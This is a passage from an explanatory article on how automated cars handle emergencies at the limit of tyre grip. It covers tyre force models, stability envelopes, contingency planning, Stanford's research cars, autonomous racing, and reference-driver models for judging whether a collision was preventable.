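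Both standards depend on how much of the journey the comparison covers. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That is a strong result if the comparison starts when she appears, but it may be weaker if the comparison starts earlier, because a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of cars might already have slowed to 10 mph. NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including their speed.

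Holding an automated vehicle to the standard of a reasonable human driver may also be too lenient. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that an automated vehicle should do whatever it can to avoid a collision, up to its physical limits, even when the other person is at fault. Few human drivers can brake and steer that well in an emergency, so a car could match a reasonable driver and still hit someone it had enough tyre grip to avoid.

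## What happens to a car at the limit of tyre grip

Apart from gravity and air resistance, every force that slows or turns a car acts through the tyres. Each tyre touches the road over a patch roughly the size of a hand. The handling limit is the point where the tyres can supply no more braking or cornering force. In the pedestrian example, this limit determines whether the car can stop within 14 m, whether it can swerve 2 m, and how fast it is going if it hits her.

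### How a tyre pushes a car sideways

A tyre has to deform before it can push a car sideways. When the front wheels turn, the rubber touching the road grips it while the wheel moves on in a slightly different direction. This bends the tread, which pushes back like a row of springs. The slip angle, α, is the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels.

At small slip angles, the sideways force grows in proportion to the angle, as Hsu (2009) explains in *Estimation and Control of Lateral Tire Forces Using Steering Torque*, a dissertation that Gerdes supervised. The ratio of force to angle is the cornering stiffness, C, which depends mainly on the tyre and changes slowly with wear, pressure and temperature. At larger angles, part of the contact patch starts to slide and the force grows more slowly. It levels off, or saturates, at μF_z, where μ is the friction coefficient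 between tyre and road and F_z is the load pressing the tyre down.

Brown, Funke and colleagues (2016) use a "brush" model of the tyre, which treats the tread as a row of bristles, in *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their formula for the size of the sideways force simplifies to:

F_y = μF_z · [1 − (1 − z)³], where z = C · tan α / (3μF_z)

When z reaches 1, the whole contact patch is sliding and the force stays at μF_z. The table below applies the formula to the front axle of X1, a two-tonne research car. The asphalt at X1's test site had a friction coefficient of 0.75. For snow, the table uses 0.25, the value that Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019) chose in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*.

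| Slip angle | Linear model | Asphalt (μ = 0.75) | Snow (μ = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5° | 1.00 kN | 0.95 kN | 0.85 kN |
| 1° | 2.00 kN | 1.80 kN | 1.45 kN |
| 3° | 6.00 kN | 4.36 kN | 2.19 kN |
| 6° | 12.0 kN | 6.19 kN | 2.20 kN |
| 10° | 20.2 kN | 6.59 kN | 2.20 kN |

A linear model, which ignores saturation, is good enough for gentle driving on asphalt, but at 6° it predicts almost twice the real force on asphalt and more than five times the real force on snow. The brush model also slightly overestimates the force, because it keeps the force constant after saturation. Lee and Yim (2024), who design a controller for slippery roads in *Path Tracking Control with Constraint on Tire Slip Angles*, note that the force can fall if a large steering angle pushes the tyre too far.

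### Braking and steering share the same grip

The limit of μF_z applies to a tyre's total force, whatever its direction. Engineers draw this as a friction circle, with braking and driving force on one axis and sideways force on the other. A tyre can produce any combination inside the circle. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) calculates the sideways force that remains while the tyre is also producing a braking force, F_x:

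F_y,max = √((μF_z)² − F_x²)

A tyre that uses half its grip for braking can still produce 87% of its maximum sideways force. At 90% braking it can produce 44%, and at full braking none. A car can therefore brake moderately and still swerve almost as hard as it could without braking, but braking close to the limit removes most of its ability to steer.

*Control for autonomous vehicles in collision avoidance maneuvers* (2021) uses a friction circle to simplify an ellipse, which allows a tyre's grip along its direction of travel to differ from its grip across it. Braking also shifts weight to the front wheels and cornering shifts it to the outside wheels, so each tyre's circle grows or shrinks with its load during the manoeuvre.

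### Losing grip at the front or the rear

If the front tyres saturate first, the car runs wide of its intended path. A controller built on the linear model responds by steering more, because in that model each extra degree of steering adds the same amount of force. Saturated tyres can't provide that extra force, so the car drifts further from its path and the controller steers further still, perhaps far enough for their grip force to fall. When grip returns, the wheels are pointing well away from the direction of travel, and the car can turn in abruptly.

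When the front tyres reach the limit of grip, more steering cannot tighten the turn, but slowing down can. Laurense, Goh and Gerdes (2017) applied this in *Path-Tracking for Autonomous Vehicles at the Limit of Friction*. Drawing on data from a professional racing driver, they proposed holding the front tyres at the slip angle that produces the most force and correcting the path by changing speed.

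Losing grip at the rear is more dangerous than losing it at the front. The front tyres keep pulling the nose into the turn, and the rear tyres can no longer balance them. The car rotates faster, which increases the slip at the rear without adding any force there. The car then spins unless something corrects the slide.

Electronic stability control, now common in ordinary cars, deals with both problems by braking individual wheels. According to Hsu, it compares the rotation the driver intends, based on the steering, with the rotation measured by sensors. It may brake the outer front wheel to stop a spin, or the inner rear wheel to help a car that is running wide. Hsu cites an estimate that it reduces single-vehicle crashes by 36%. It cannot act until the car has departed from the driver's intention, because it does not measure how much grip remains.

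### The single-track model

To predict a spin, a planner needs a model in which the car can rotate. The usual choice is the single-track or "bicycle" model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. At constant speed v, it describes the car's motion with two quantities. The sideslip angle, β, is the angle between the direction in which the body points and the direction in which it travels. The yaw rate, r, is how fast the body rotates about a vertical axis. For small steering angles, they change as follows:

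- rate of change of β = (F_f + F_r) / (m · v) − r
- rate of change of r = (a · F_f − b · F_r) / I

F_f and F_r are the sideways forces on the front and rear axles, m is the car's mass, I is its resistance to rotation, and a and b are the distances from its centre of mass to the front and rear axles. The second equation shows why the car spins when the rear tyres saturate. In a steady turn, a · F_f equals b · F_r. If F_r stops growing while F_f continues to grow, a · F_f exceeds b · F_r and the yaw rate keeps rising.

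*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies a standard stability test to a linear version of this model. Written out, the main condition for stability is:

C_f · C_r · L² / (m · v²) + b · C_r − a · C_f > 0

Here L is the distance between the axles, and C_f and C_r are the slopes of the front and rear force curves at the current slip angle. P1, an older research car from Gerdes's laboratory, has a mass of 1,725 kg, with a = 1.35 m and b = 1.15 m. In the tyres' linear range, C_f is 75,000 N per radian and C_r is 135,000 N per radian. Since b · C_r is then greater than a · C_f, the car is stable at any speed. But if the rear tyres come so close to saturation that C_r falls to 30,000 N per radian, the car becomes unstable above about 40 km/h.

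### Drawing the stable region

A phase portrait shows the same behaviour on a graph, with sideslip on one axis and yaw rate on the other. Each point represents one state of the car, and arrows show how that state will change if the speed and steering angle stay the same. The arrows near the middle lead towards steady driving, while those further out lead towards a spin.

*Vehicle control synthesis using phase portraits of planar dynamics* (Bobier-Tiu, Beal and colleagues, 2018) relates the edges of the stable region to the lines along which sideslip or yaw rate changes at a constant rate. The region depends on the steering angle, the speed and the friction coefficient (von Vietinghoff, Lu and Kiencke, *Detection of Critical Driving Situations using Phase Plane Method*). A planner that overestimates friction will therefore treat some unstable states as safe. The phase portrait also assumes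 constant speed, which is unrealistic for a car braking in an emergency. *Coupled lateral-longitudinal vehicle dynamics and control design with three-dimensional state portraits* (Beal and Boyd, 2018) adds a third dimension to account for changing speed.

A planner can use such a region as a constraint. Beal and Gerdes (2013) did this for a car with a human driver in *Model Predictive Control for Vehicle Stabilization at the Limits of Handling*, and Brown and colleagues adapted it to automated driving. Their stable handling envelope has four sides, which come from two limits:

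- |r| ≤ μg / v
- |β − b · r / v| ≤ α_peak

The first limit is the highest yaw rate that the tyres can sustain in a steady turn. At 50 km/h, it is about 36° per second when the friction coefficient μ is 0.9 and 20° per second when μ is 0.5. The second limit is the slip angle at which the rear tyres saturate. From any state inside the envelope, some steering angle will keep the car inside it.

The envelope is conservative, since Brown and colleagues found that a car could leave it briefly and still return. They added slack variables to its limits, and to the limits that keep the car on the road and away from obstacles, so that the controller can exceed a limit at a penalty. The designer has to decide which breach is worse and set the penalties to match. Alsterda and colleagues made the penalty for leaving the road ten times the penalty for leaving the stable region, so their car would risk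 a spin to stay on the road.

Limiting only one of the two quantities can send the car out of control. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) examines a safety filter that limits P1's sideslip in one direction but does not limit its yaw rate. The filter corrects the steering only when the car approaches the sideslip limit. Above 12.9 m/s, or about 46 km/h, a correction that reduces sideslip at first will later increase it, so the filter has to steer harder and harder. In one calculation, starting from zero sideslip, the car recovered only from yaw rates between −5° and 29° per second. Outside that range, the car went out of control because its yaw rate grew without bound, even though the filter kept sideslip within its limit. The calculation assumes linear tyres, and on a real car the front tyres would saturate before the steering went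 that far.

Errors in the vehicle model can also take a car outside its envelope. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) allows for this by moving the envelope's limits inwards according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. In one case, a controller designed for a saloon had to control a sports car that was braking in a turn on a road with good grip. The car exceeded the limit on rear slip by a factor of 1.85 without the adjustment, but stayed within the limit with it. The adjustment leaves the car less room to manoeuvre.

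### Drifting under control

A car can leave the stable region without going into a spin. In a drift, the rear tyres slide while the car travels round a curve at a steady speed, sideslip angle and yaw rate. Engineers find these steady drifts by setting the rates of change of all three to zero and solving for the forces. *GP-enhanced Autonomous Drifting Framework using ADMM-based iLQR* (2025), for instance, fixes the steering angle at 20° and calculates drifts round circles with radii from 20 to 45 m.

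A drift is an unstable equilibrium. It is a saddle point on the phase portrait, where some arrows lead in and others lead away, so a small disturbance grows unless the controller corrects it. Velenis, Frazzoli and Tsiotras showed in *On Steady-State Cornering Equilibria for Wheeled Vehicles with Drift* that a linear controller can stabilise such a state by adjusting how fast the wheels turn relative to the road. This can work because, as the friction circle shows, more driving force at the rear leaves less sideways force there, so the throttle can help control the car's rotation even while the rear tyres slide.

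Newer drift controllers are designed to depend less on an exact model. *GP-enhanced Autonomous Drifting Framework using ADMM-based iLQR* adds a learned correction to the vehicle's equations. *Dual-Envelope Constrained Nonlinear MPC for Distributed Drive Electric Vehicles Drifting* (2026) uses an electric car whose motors can drive individual wheels, which gives the controller another way to rotate the car. It also uses a larger envelope, because a drift can lie outside the usual one. A car that can control a drift can recover from states that an ordinary planner would have to avoid, although an automated taxi may rarely need to.

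### Stopping or swerving for the pedestrian

The simplest way to calculate what the car can do to protect the pedestrian is to treat it as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². Planners also use this model. In *A Hierarchical Model Predictive Control Framework for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, Falcone, Borrelli and colleagues plan the path with a point mass and steer along it with a more detailed controller.

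Suppose the car is travelling at speed v and needs a time t to react. The distances it needs to stop, and to move sideways by d without braking, are:

- stopping: v · t + v² / (2μg)
- swerving: v · t + v · √(2d / (μg))

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.9, a car needs about 15.1 m to stop and about 13.5 m to swerve 2 m sideways. It can therefore just miss a pedestrian 14 m away by swerving, but not by braking.

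| Conditions | Distance to stop | Speed at 14 m if it only brakes | Distance to swerve 2 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| μ = 0.9, full braking | 15.1 m | 16 km/h | 13.5 m |
| μ = 0.9, braking capped at 4 m/s² | 28.3 m | 38 km/h | 13.5 m |
| μ = 0.5, full braking | 23.8 m | 35 km/h | 16.7 m |

If the coefficient is only 0.5, as it might be in the rain, the car can no longer swerve around her within 14 m and hits her whatever it does. A software limit on braking can do more harm than bad weather, because the car hits her more slowly when it brakes fully in the wet than when its braking is capped at 4 m/s² on the dry road, which uses less than half the grip available there.

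The result is just as sensitive to speed. At 47 km/h on the dry road, the car would stop about 40 cm short of her, so nobody would have to decide whether it should cross the double yellow line.

Setting the two distances equal gives the speed above which swerving needs less room than stopping. The delay cancels out, and the rest simplifies to:

v = 2 · √(2dμg)

With a friction coefficient of 0.9, a 2 m swerve takes less distance than stopping at speeds above about 43 km/h. This is because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. At 30 km/h, stopping takes 6.4 m and swerving 8.1 m. At 80 km/h, stopping takes 34.6 m and swerving 21.6 m. The threshold is lower on a slippery road, at about 32 km/h with a coefficient of 0.5.

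### Half a metre of margin

On a dry road, the car has room to swerve with about half a metre to spare, a distance it covers in 0.035 seconds. Brown and colleagues' controller calculates a new command every 0.01 seconds, so it can calculate three or four commands in that time.

The point-mass model leaves out several effects that could eliminate this margin. It gives the car its full sideways acceleration immediately, whereas a real car first has to turn its front wheels, then build up force in the tyres and start to rotate. The model also ignores the car's length and width, and the shift of weight between its wheels. Even without these effects, the margin disappears if the friction coefficient is about 0.81 instead of 0.9.

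When the point has moved 2 m to the side, it is still moving sideways at nearly 6 m/s and travelling at about 23° to the road. Stopping that sideways motion takes it another 2 m across, well into the oncoming lane. If the car had to be travelling straight again by the time it reached the pedestrian, it would need 17.4 m. A swerve at full grip also requires the highest yaw rate that the stable handling envelope allows, leaving no margin for a steering error or a damp patch.

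A planner that relied on the point-mass model alone could choose a swerve that the car could not perform. If the car tried the swerve and failed, it might still hit the pedestrian, and at a higher speed than if it had braked from the start. *Optimal Planning and Control for Hazard Avoidance of Front-Wheel Steered Ground Vehicles*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, solves the avoidance problem for a point mass, which is quick to compute, and then extends the solution to a single-track model with realistic tyres. When the margin is only half a metre, choosing between braking and swerving requires a model at least that accurate.

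### Why friction is hard to measure in advance

All these calculations need a value for friction, and the table of tyre forces shows why friction is hard to estimate. At a slip angle of 0.5°, the tyres produce 0.95 kN on asphalt and 0.85 kN on snow, although the maximum forces on the two surfaces differ by a factor of three. Wear or low tyre pressure could easily cause a difference as small as the one at 0.5°. The forces differ clearly only at larger slip angles, when the car on snow has little grip left.

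The same is true of braking. A car that slows at 2 m/s² on a dry road uses less than a quarter of the available grip. Its deceleration shows that the road can supply this much grip, but not whether it could supply more.

Hsu found that an estimate of maximum grip based on sideways force became reliable only once the tyres were using about 80% of that maximum. Measuring the torque in the steering system lowered this threshold to about 50%, which is still more than a car uses in most ordinary driving. Sideways force acts slightly behind the centre of the contact patch, so it tends to straighten the wheel. As the rear of the patch starts to slide, the force moves forwards and this straightening effect weakens, well before the force itself reaches its maximum. Human drivers feel this as the steering going light.

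Laurense and colleagues found that a car following a path at the limit by steering alone needs to know friction to within about 2%, which is more accurate than real-time methods could manage in 2017. Their approach, which holds the best slip angle, needs much less accuracy. Accuracy also matters less in the pedestrian example, where a 2% error changes the swerve by only about 9 cm.

Another way is to estimate friction before the tyres reach the surface. *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* (2020) describes a planner that can use predictions of the friction ahead, for example from camera images, to adjust its model of what the car can do. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) maps friction along routes a vehicle has already driven. It applies a smoother, an algorithm that corrects earlier estimates with later measurements. Such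 a map suits a fleet that repeatedly covers the same streets, but one made in the morning may be wrong by evening if the road freezes.

### Keeping an escape plan ready

A car that can't measure the friction ahead can at least avoid depending on a single value for it. Alsterda and colleagues developed contingency model predictive control for this purpose. Their controller plans two trajectories at once, a normal one and an emergency one, whereas an ordinary predictive controller plans only one. Both plans must begin with the same steering command, so that after carrying it out, the car should still be able to follow either plan.

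In one example, a car approaches a left turn on a snowy road at 5 m/s. The normal plan assumes a friction coefficient of 0.25, and the emergency plan assumes ice, with a coefficient of 0.10. At that speed, the tightest possible turn has a radius of about 10 m on snow and 25 m on ice. A car that follows the centre of the lane until it meets the ice cannot make the turn, so the controller steers the car wide beforehand and starts turning early. If there is no ice, the wider path has little disadvantage.

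Alsterda and Gerdes (2021) extended the method to obstacles in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*. Their example is a point that moves forward one unit per step towards a hurdle that may spring up ten steps away. To clear the hurdle, the point would have to be one unit higher. A controller that always plans to clear it climbs 0.1 units per step. The contingency controller climbs P / (P + 9) units in the first step, where P is the weight on the emergency plan. For P = 0.25, that is 0.027 units, about a quarter of the other controller's climb. With P = 0, the point stays level until it has to climb.

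The designer can set the weight without knowing the true probability of the hazard. In simulations where the hurdle had a 10% chance of rising at each step, a weight of about 25% performed best on average. A poor choice of weight makes the movement less efficient but does not remove the escape route. This is an advantage over the risk-based planners, which need a probability for every collision. Alsterda and Gerdes note that engineers may not feel comfortable using probability to predict a child's movement. Their method only requires engineers to decide that the child might run out and that the car must be able to respond.

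The guarantee is weaker on a real car than in this example, where the point has to clear the hurdle. The controller in Alsterda and colleagues' car treats its safety limits as soft constraints, and in the ice test the car still slid 20 cm past the edge of the road. They blame this partly on their simplified tyre model, which sometimes predicted more force than the ice could supply. The controller could only steer, and they acknowledge that slowing down might have been the simplest solution.

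Other software also has to identify the hazard first, and the planner needs a limit on how quickly it can develop. In a later test with a parked car, the planner used limits of 1 m on how far the door could open and 2 m/s on how fast. If a door could open instantly, the only safe path would be one that cleared the fully open door. A pedestrian between parked cars falls between these two cases, because she needs a moment to step out but can start at any time.

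*SCRAMPPI* (2026) prepares for hidden ice differently. It calculates in advance how a car can get from any point on the road to a shoulder where the grip is known. The car drives normally until the planner commands more acceleration than the surface can supply, then switches to the recovery manoeuvre. The evaluation covered 25 combinations of road and friction, with the slippery streaks hidden from the planner. But the method decides when to switch by comparing the command with the actual friction under the car. On a real road, the car would have to infer that friction from its failure to respond, when it may already be sliding.

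## What tests on race tracks, ice and staged emergencies show

Engineers can study how a sliding car behaves by making one slide somewhere safe. Gerdes's laboratory has done this since at least 2009, first on gravel and dirt, then on a race track and on ice.

In one early test, engineers deliberately sent P1, the older research car from the stability example, into a curve much faster than its tyres could support. The test took place on a car park where gravel lay over the asphalt and the friction coefficient varied between 0.4 and 0.6. The accelerator stayed at a constant setting, and the controller could only steer. Tyler Brown reports in *Handling at the Limits* that the car ran up to 10.7 m wide of its path and pointed up to 19° away from the intended direction, but did not spin.

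The team concluded that its steering control could handle a misjudgement of friction. That is fair with regard to spinning, but 10.7 m is about three lanes, and on a road the car would have hit anything at the roadside. The next version, for the laboratory's Audi TTS, added feedforward steering and speed control. On a rough dirt track with the same range of friction, the Audi followed its path closely.

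The engineers plotted the Audi's braking and acceleration against its cornering to check that it was using all its grip. An expert racing driver eases off the brakes as he turns into a corner, so the points on his plot nearly trace the friction circle. The Audi's plot looked roughly similar.

### Pikes Peak and Thunderhill

The Audi, nicknamed Shelley, became known for driving up Pikes Peak in Colorado with nobody at the wheel in September 2010. It completed the 12.42-mile rally course in 27 minutes, according to Audi (2010), an average of about 28 mph. Race officials would have expected an expert in a similar car to take about 17 minutes, an average of about 44 mph.

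The run only partly tested the car at the limit, because the plan that summer was to drive the whole course slowly and selected segments at full speed. Many of the difficulties were with navigation. The mountain blocked the line of sight to the GPS base stations, and other users' radio signals interfered with the corrections. On five other runs, the car paused briefly to confirm its reading of the route data.

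The laboratory then moved to paved tracks. By 2012, Shelley was lapping the 3-mile circuit at Thunderhill in under two and a half minutes and passing 120 mph on the straights. Carey (2012) wrote in *Shelley, Stanford's robotic racecar, hits the track* that its lap times rivalled those of professional drivers. Later, more careful comparisons differ on which human drivers the car could match.

In late 2014, Shelley's opponent was David Vodden, the track's chief executive, driving the same car. Stanford Magazine's *Robo-Coupe* (2015) reports that Shelley either won by 0.4 seconds or lost by 0.5, depending on where on the circuit the engineers started the lap. Moving the starting point replaces part of one lap with part of the next. Because this can shift the result by 0.9 seconds, the comparison is best read as a draw. In the previous comparison, Shelley had been a few seconds behind.

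Kapania (2016), who wrote his dissertation on the automated car Shelley, claimed that it performed comparably to a professional driver. Kegelman (2018), in *Learning From Professional Race Car Drivers to Make Automated Vehicles Safer*, found that the car was as fast as a skilled driver but slower than an expert. Kegelman's account seems more reliable because he also investigated why the car was slower. He plotted the human drivers and the car on phase portraits and found that the humans drove closer to the edge of the stable region and sometimes crossed it, while the car always stayed inside.

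Kegelman also measured professional drivers in real vintage-car races. Two drivers in the same car took measurably different lines but had similar lap times, so following one ideal path exactly may matter less than engineers had assumed. He suggested that emergency software should also cover the full range of a car's performance, including states that a conservative controller avoids.

Some of Shelley's speed came from repetition. Kapania's software used the errors from earlier driving to correct its commands on the next attempt. This works well on a circuit, where the car returns to the same corner two minutes later, but a car has no earlier attempt to learn from when the pedestrian steps out on the two-lane road. Other work with Shelley applied more directly to road driving. Joseph Funke, another of Gerdes's students, analysed the car's manoeuvrability on the track to develop algorithms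 for emergency lane changes (Stanford News, 2016).

### A vehicle model trained on asphalt and ice

Shelley's controller relied on a physics-based model, and engineers had to give it the friction value in advance. In a 2019 study in *Science Robotics*, Nathan Spielberg, Gerdes and three colleagues replaced this model with a neural network.

The two-layer network learned from 200,000 trajectories calculated from physics, from laps at Thunderhill and from drives on an icy test track near the Arctic Circle. According to Cosmos, the network's inputs were the current measurements and those from the three previous time steps. Friction was not an input. However, the same steering angle turns a car less on snow than on asphalt, so the recent measurements contain some information about the surface, which the network could use to predict the car's next movement.

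A physics-based model with one fixed friction value has no such flexibility. According to slides from a talk by Spielberg (2022), *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, this model did worst when it was fitted to the dry and icy data together, because it ended up with an average set of parameters. An average can be wrong for both surfaces. For example, a coefficient of 0.5, halfway between the asphalt and snow values in the tyre table, would overestimate the maximum force on snow by a factor of two and underestimate it on asphalt by a third.

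The study included two separate track comparisons, which press reports sometimes merge. In the first, Shelley ran under the physics-based controller and had lap times comparable to a skilled amateur's over ten consecutive trials. In the second, a Volkswagen GTI named Niki drove with the physics-based model and then with the network. The paper claims the network performed better, while Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019) describes the two as similar. The network had a clearer advantage in simulation, especially where high and low friction were mixed.

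The network had to infer friction, so matching a physics-based model that already had the right value is still a good result. But the network performed poorly in conditions outside its training data, and it probably has the same difficulty in gentle driving as any other method of estimating friction.

Work after the 2019 study put the network inside a model predictive controller, where it could help choose the manoeuvre as well as the steering angle. This controller performed about as well as the one with the physics-based model on high-friction surfaces, and better in low-friction racing. In a final test on ice, with higher speeds and more variation in both grip and curvature, the car stayed within 20 cm of its path.

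### Drifting alone and in pairs

Unlike Shelley, which stayed inside the stable region, MARTY was built to leave it. MARTY is a 1981 DeLorean that Jonathan Goh and his colleagues at Stanford converted into an electric drift car. In 2015, it could hold a continuous circular drift at a large angle, as Stanford News' *Introducing MARTY, Stanford's self-driving, electric, drifting DeLorean* reports. A steady circle is the easiest drift to control because the controller only has to keep the car near one equilibrium.

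Four years later, Goh laid out a kilometre-long course of cones at Thunderhill, with turns in both directions. The car had to switch from drifting one way to drifting the other, passing through states that are not equilibria. It had GPS coordinates and a path calculated on Goh's laptop, so it did not need to see the track, according to Stanford News (2019). Digital Trends reports that it finished without knocking over a cone. Gerdes linked the project to his aim of avoiding every physically avoidable collision, according to Fox News.

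Drifting also exposed an error in the tyre model. In *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting*, Broadbent, Weber and colleagues (2024) compared the brush model with a neural network that predicts the sideways force on the front tyres. They tested both in the same predictive controller on a full-scale car built for drifting. When the controller used the front brakes, the car followed the path much better with the network. They suggest that the network captured effects that the brush model leaves out. The result matters for emergencies because a car that brakes while swerving needs braking and sideways force from its front tyres at the same time.

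In July 2024, after almost seven years of joint research by Toyota Research Institute and Stanford, Toyota announced that two automated Supras had drifted one behind the other (Toyota, 2024). The test took place at Thunderhill with a person aboard each car. The institute's software controlled the lead car and Stanford's controlled the chase car (ASME, *Tandem Drifting on Autopilot*). The chase car's task was harder because it had to stay close to the lead car without hitting it while controlling its own slide. Both cars used model predictive control and kept replanning as they moved.

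Toyota presents the second car as a closer approximation to traffic, where a vehicle must react quickly to other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. But according to Autonomous Vehicle International, the two Supras shared their positions and planned paths over a dedicated Wi-Fi network, and a pedestrian would not provide that information. The experiment is good evidence that a controller can avoid another car while its own rear tyres are sliding, but weak evidence about predicting what other people will do.

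### A race against unknown opponents

Automated racing removes that help. In April 2024, eight teams took part in the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, on the Yas Marina Formula 1 circuit. The organisers supplied identical 550-horsepower cars, and each team wrote its own software. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the software from the Technical University of Munich that won the four-car final.

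Their car reached about 70 m/s (250 km/h) and accelerations of around 20 m/s², more than twice what an ordinary tyre can supply on a dry road. On its fastest lap in prequalifying, it stayed within 1 m of its planned path except at one corner. Its best time was up to 10% slower than that of Daniil Kvyat, a professional racing driver. This result is hard to compare with Shelley's draw with Vodden, because the two human drivers were of very different standards.

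Hoffmann and colleagues cite measurements in which grip varied by 50% or more around a single race track, where friction is supposed to be known. They divided the track into a grid and gave each cell a multiplier that raised or lowered the accelerations the planner could use there. Cells away from the racing line got lower values because less data was available there and they might be covered in debris. The multipliers also compensated for weaknesses in the control software, so the grid recorded how much grip the car could use at each point, which may be less than the road offered.

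The tyres also had less grip at the start of every session because they were cold, and the teams were not allowed to warm them beforehand. The Munich team measured the accelerations its car could reach at different tyre temperatures and built a model of the warm-up into its planner. In the final, this let the car go faster than its rivals on cool tyres.

A simplified limit in the controller can leave available grip unused. The team previously approximated the friction circle with a diamond, which is quick to compute, and then switched to an octagon. If both shapes have their corners on the circle, a car using half its grip for braking can use up to 50% of its grip for cornering under the diamond and 79% under the octagon. The circle itself would allow 87%. Part of what looks like a physical limit may therefore come from an engineer's choice to simplify the calculation.

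The team worked up to these speeds gradually, first testing anti-lock braking and traction control on straights and in corners with plenty of run-off, then raising the target acceleration corner by corner. The planner could slightly exceed its acceleration limits to help avoid another car, which makes sense because the limits are estimates.

None of this prevented a crash in an earlier round, caused by a wrong prediction about another car. Two cars were taking turns trying to overtake each other. The Munich software predicted that the car in front would take the usual line through the next two corners, and planned to follow it, but the other car braked early and they collided. The software had based its predictions largely on the fastest line round the track, on the reasonable assumption that every competitor wanted the fastest lap. The robotaxi that turned left across a speeding car had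 made a similar mistake in predicting that the other driver would obey the lane markings. After the crash, the Munich team ran extensive simulations of overtaking with different settings for how the cars interact, and it won the final from third place on the grid.

### Emergencies staged on purpose

Most road emergencies begin at ordinary speeds, without warning to the driver or computer in control. Engineers stage them on closed courses by suddenly putting an obstacle in the vehicle's path or changing the grip of the surface under it.

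One series of trials put a Volvo FH16 heavy lorry through a range of critical scenarios, using a planner that adapted to the local friction. On slippery ground, the planner avoided manoeuvres that the lorry could not perform, and where grip was good, it used more of it. A fixed, cautious friction value would also have ruled out the impossible manoeuvres, but it would have left available grip unused, and in the pedestrian example, too little braking did more harm than rain.

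Some collisions are impossible to avoid, so a staged test needs a standard for success. One such standard is a reference driver, a model of a competent human driver that engineers run through the same scenario as the automated vehicle. If the model avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable and the vehicle should avoid it too.

UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated driving on motorways, contains two driver models. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) explains that they are used to separate preventable scenarios, in which the vehicle must avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones, in which it only has to reduce the severity. Both models brake fully once they detect a danger and otherwise do nothing.

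Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 90 km/h when a car doing 60 km/h cuts in ahead and holds its speed. The automated vehicle is closing the gap at 8.3 m/s. If the reference driver takes a time t to react and then brakes at b, it avoids a collision when the gap is larger than:

Δv · t + Δv² / (2b)

Δv is the difference in speed. Only this difference matters, because the vehicle just has to slow to 60 km/h, not stop, before it reaches the other car.

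| Reaction time | Braking | Shortest gap that counts as preventable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8.5 m |
| 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 12.7 m |
| 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 16.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 21.2 m |

A cut-in at 15 m is preventable in the first two rows and unpreventable in the others. An automated vehicle that hit the other car would therefore fail the test under the assumptions in the first two rows and pass it under the rest. The test is easier for a manufacturer to pass when the reference driver reacts slowly and has weak brakes.

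The regulation's figures fall within this range. One model allows 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and a further 0.75 seconds to begin braking, which then builds up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², over 0.6 seconds. In this example, it needs about 16.5 m. The second model allows only 0.35 seconds before braking at 6 m/s², which gives 8.7 m. Part of the difference arises because the second model starts timing later, when the other car is already 30 cm over the lane marking.

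Neither model accounts for anticipation. A careful driver who notices a car drifting towards the lane marking may ease off before there is an emergency. If he has already slowed by 2 m/s when the cut-in begins, he needs 12.0 m instead of 16.8 m in the third row of the table. The 2022 study compared the regulation's models with RSS, which also treats the reaction as all or nothing, and with the Fuzzy Safety Model, which can brake gently in anticipation. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios classed as unpreventable, and the fuzzy model agreed best with real traffic data. The fuzzy model's developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be welcome, but the direction of the result is hardly surprising. The model has since been included in a proposal to amend the regulation.

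The regulation's models also never swerve. This may be sensible on a motorway, where a swerve could take the car into another lane of fast traffic. But in version A of the pedestrian example, a model that only brakes would class the collision as unpreventable, although the car can just swerve clear of her.

Waymo uses a different model, called NIEON, of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. Waymo has applied it to tests on a closed course and to simulated reconstructions of real crashes. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, published in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions in which it had to respond to someone else's error, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Few human drivers are as attentive as the model, so the comparison is demanding. But Waymo supplied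 both the software and the model it was compared with, and the set of crashes was small.

The company says its car hit the girl in Santa Monica at under 6 mph and that an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, a figure that also came from a model. If both cars started at 17 mph and braked at 7 m/s², a reaction about 0.3 seconds faster would account for the whole difference. A model driver who reacted 0.1 seconds sooner would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who reacted 0.1 seconds later at about 16 mph. An advantage of this size is worth having, but anyone checking it needs to know how the model's response time was derived.

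### What carries over to the road

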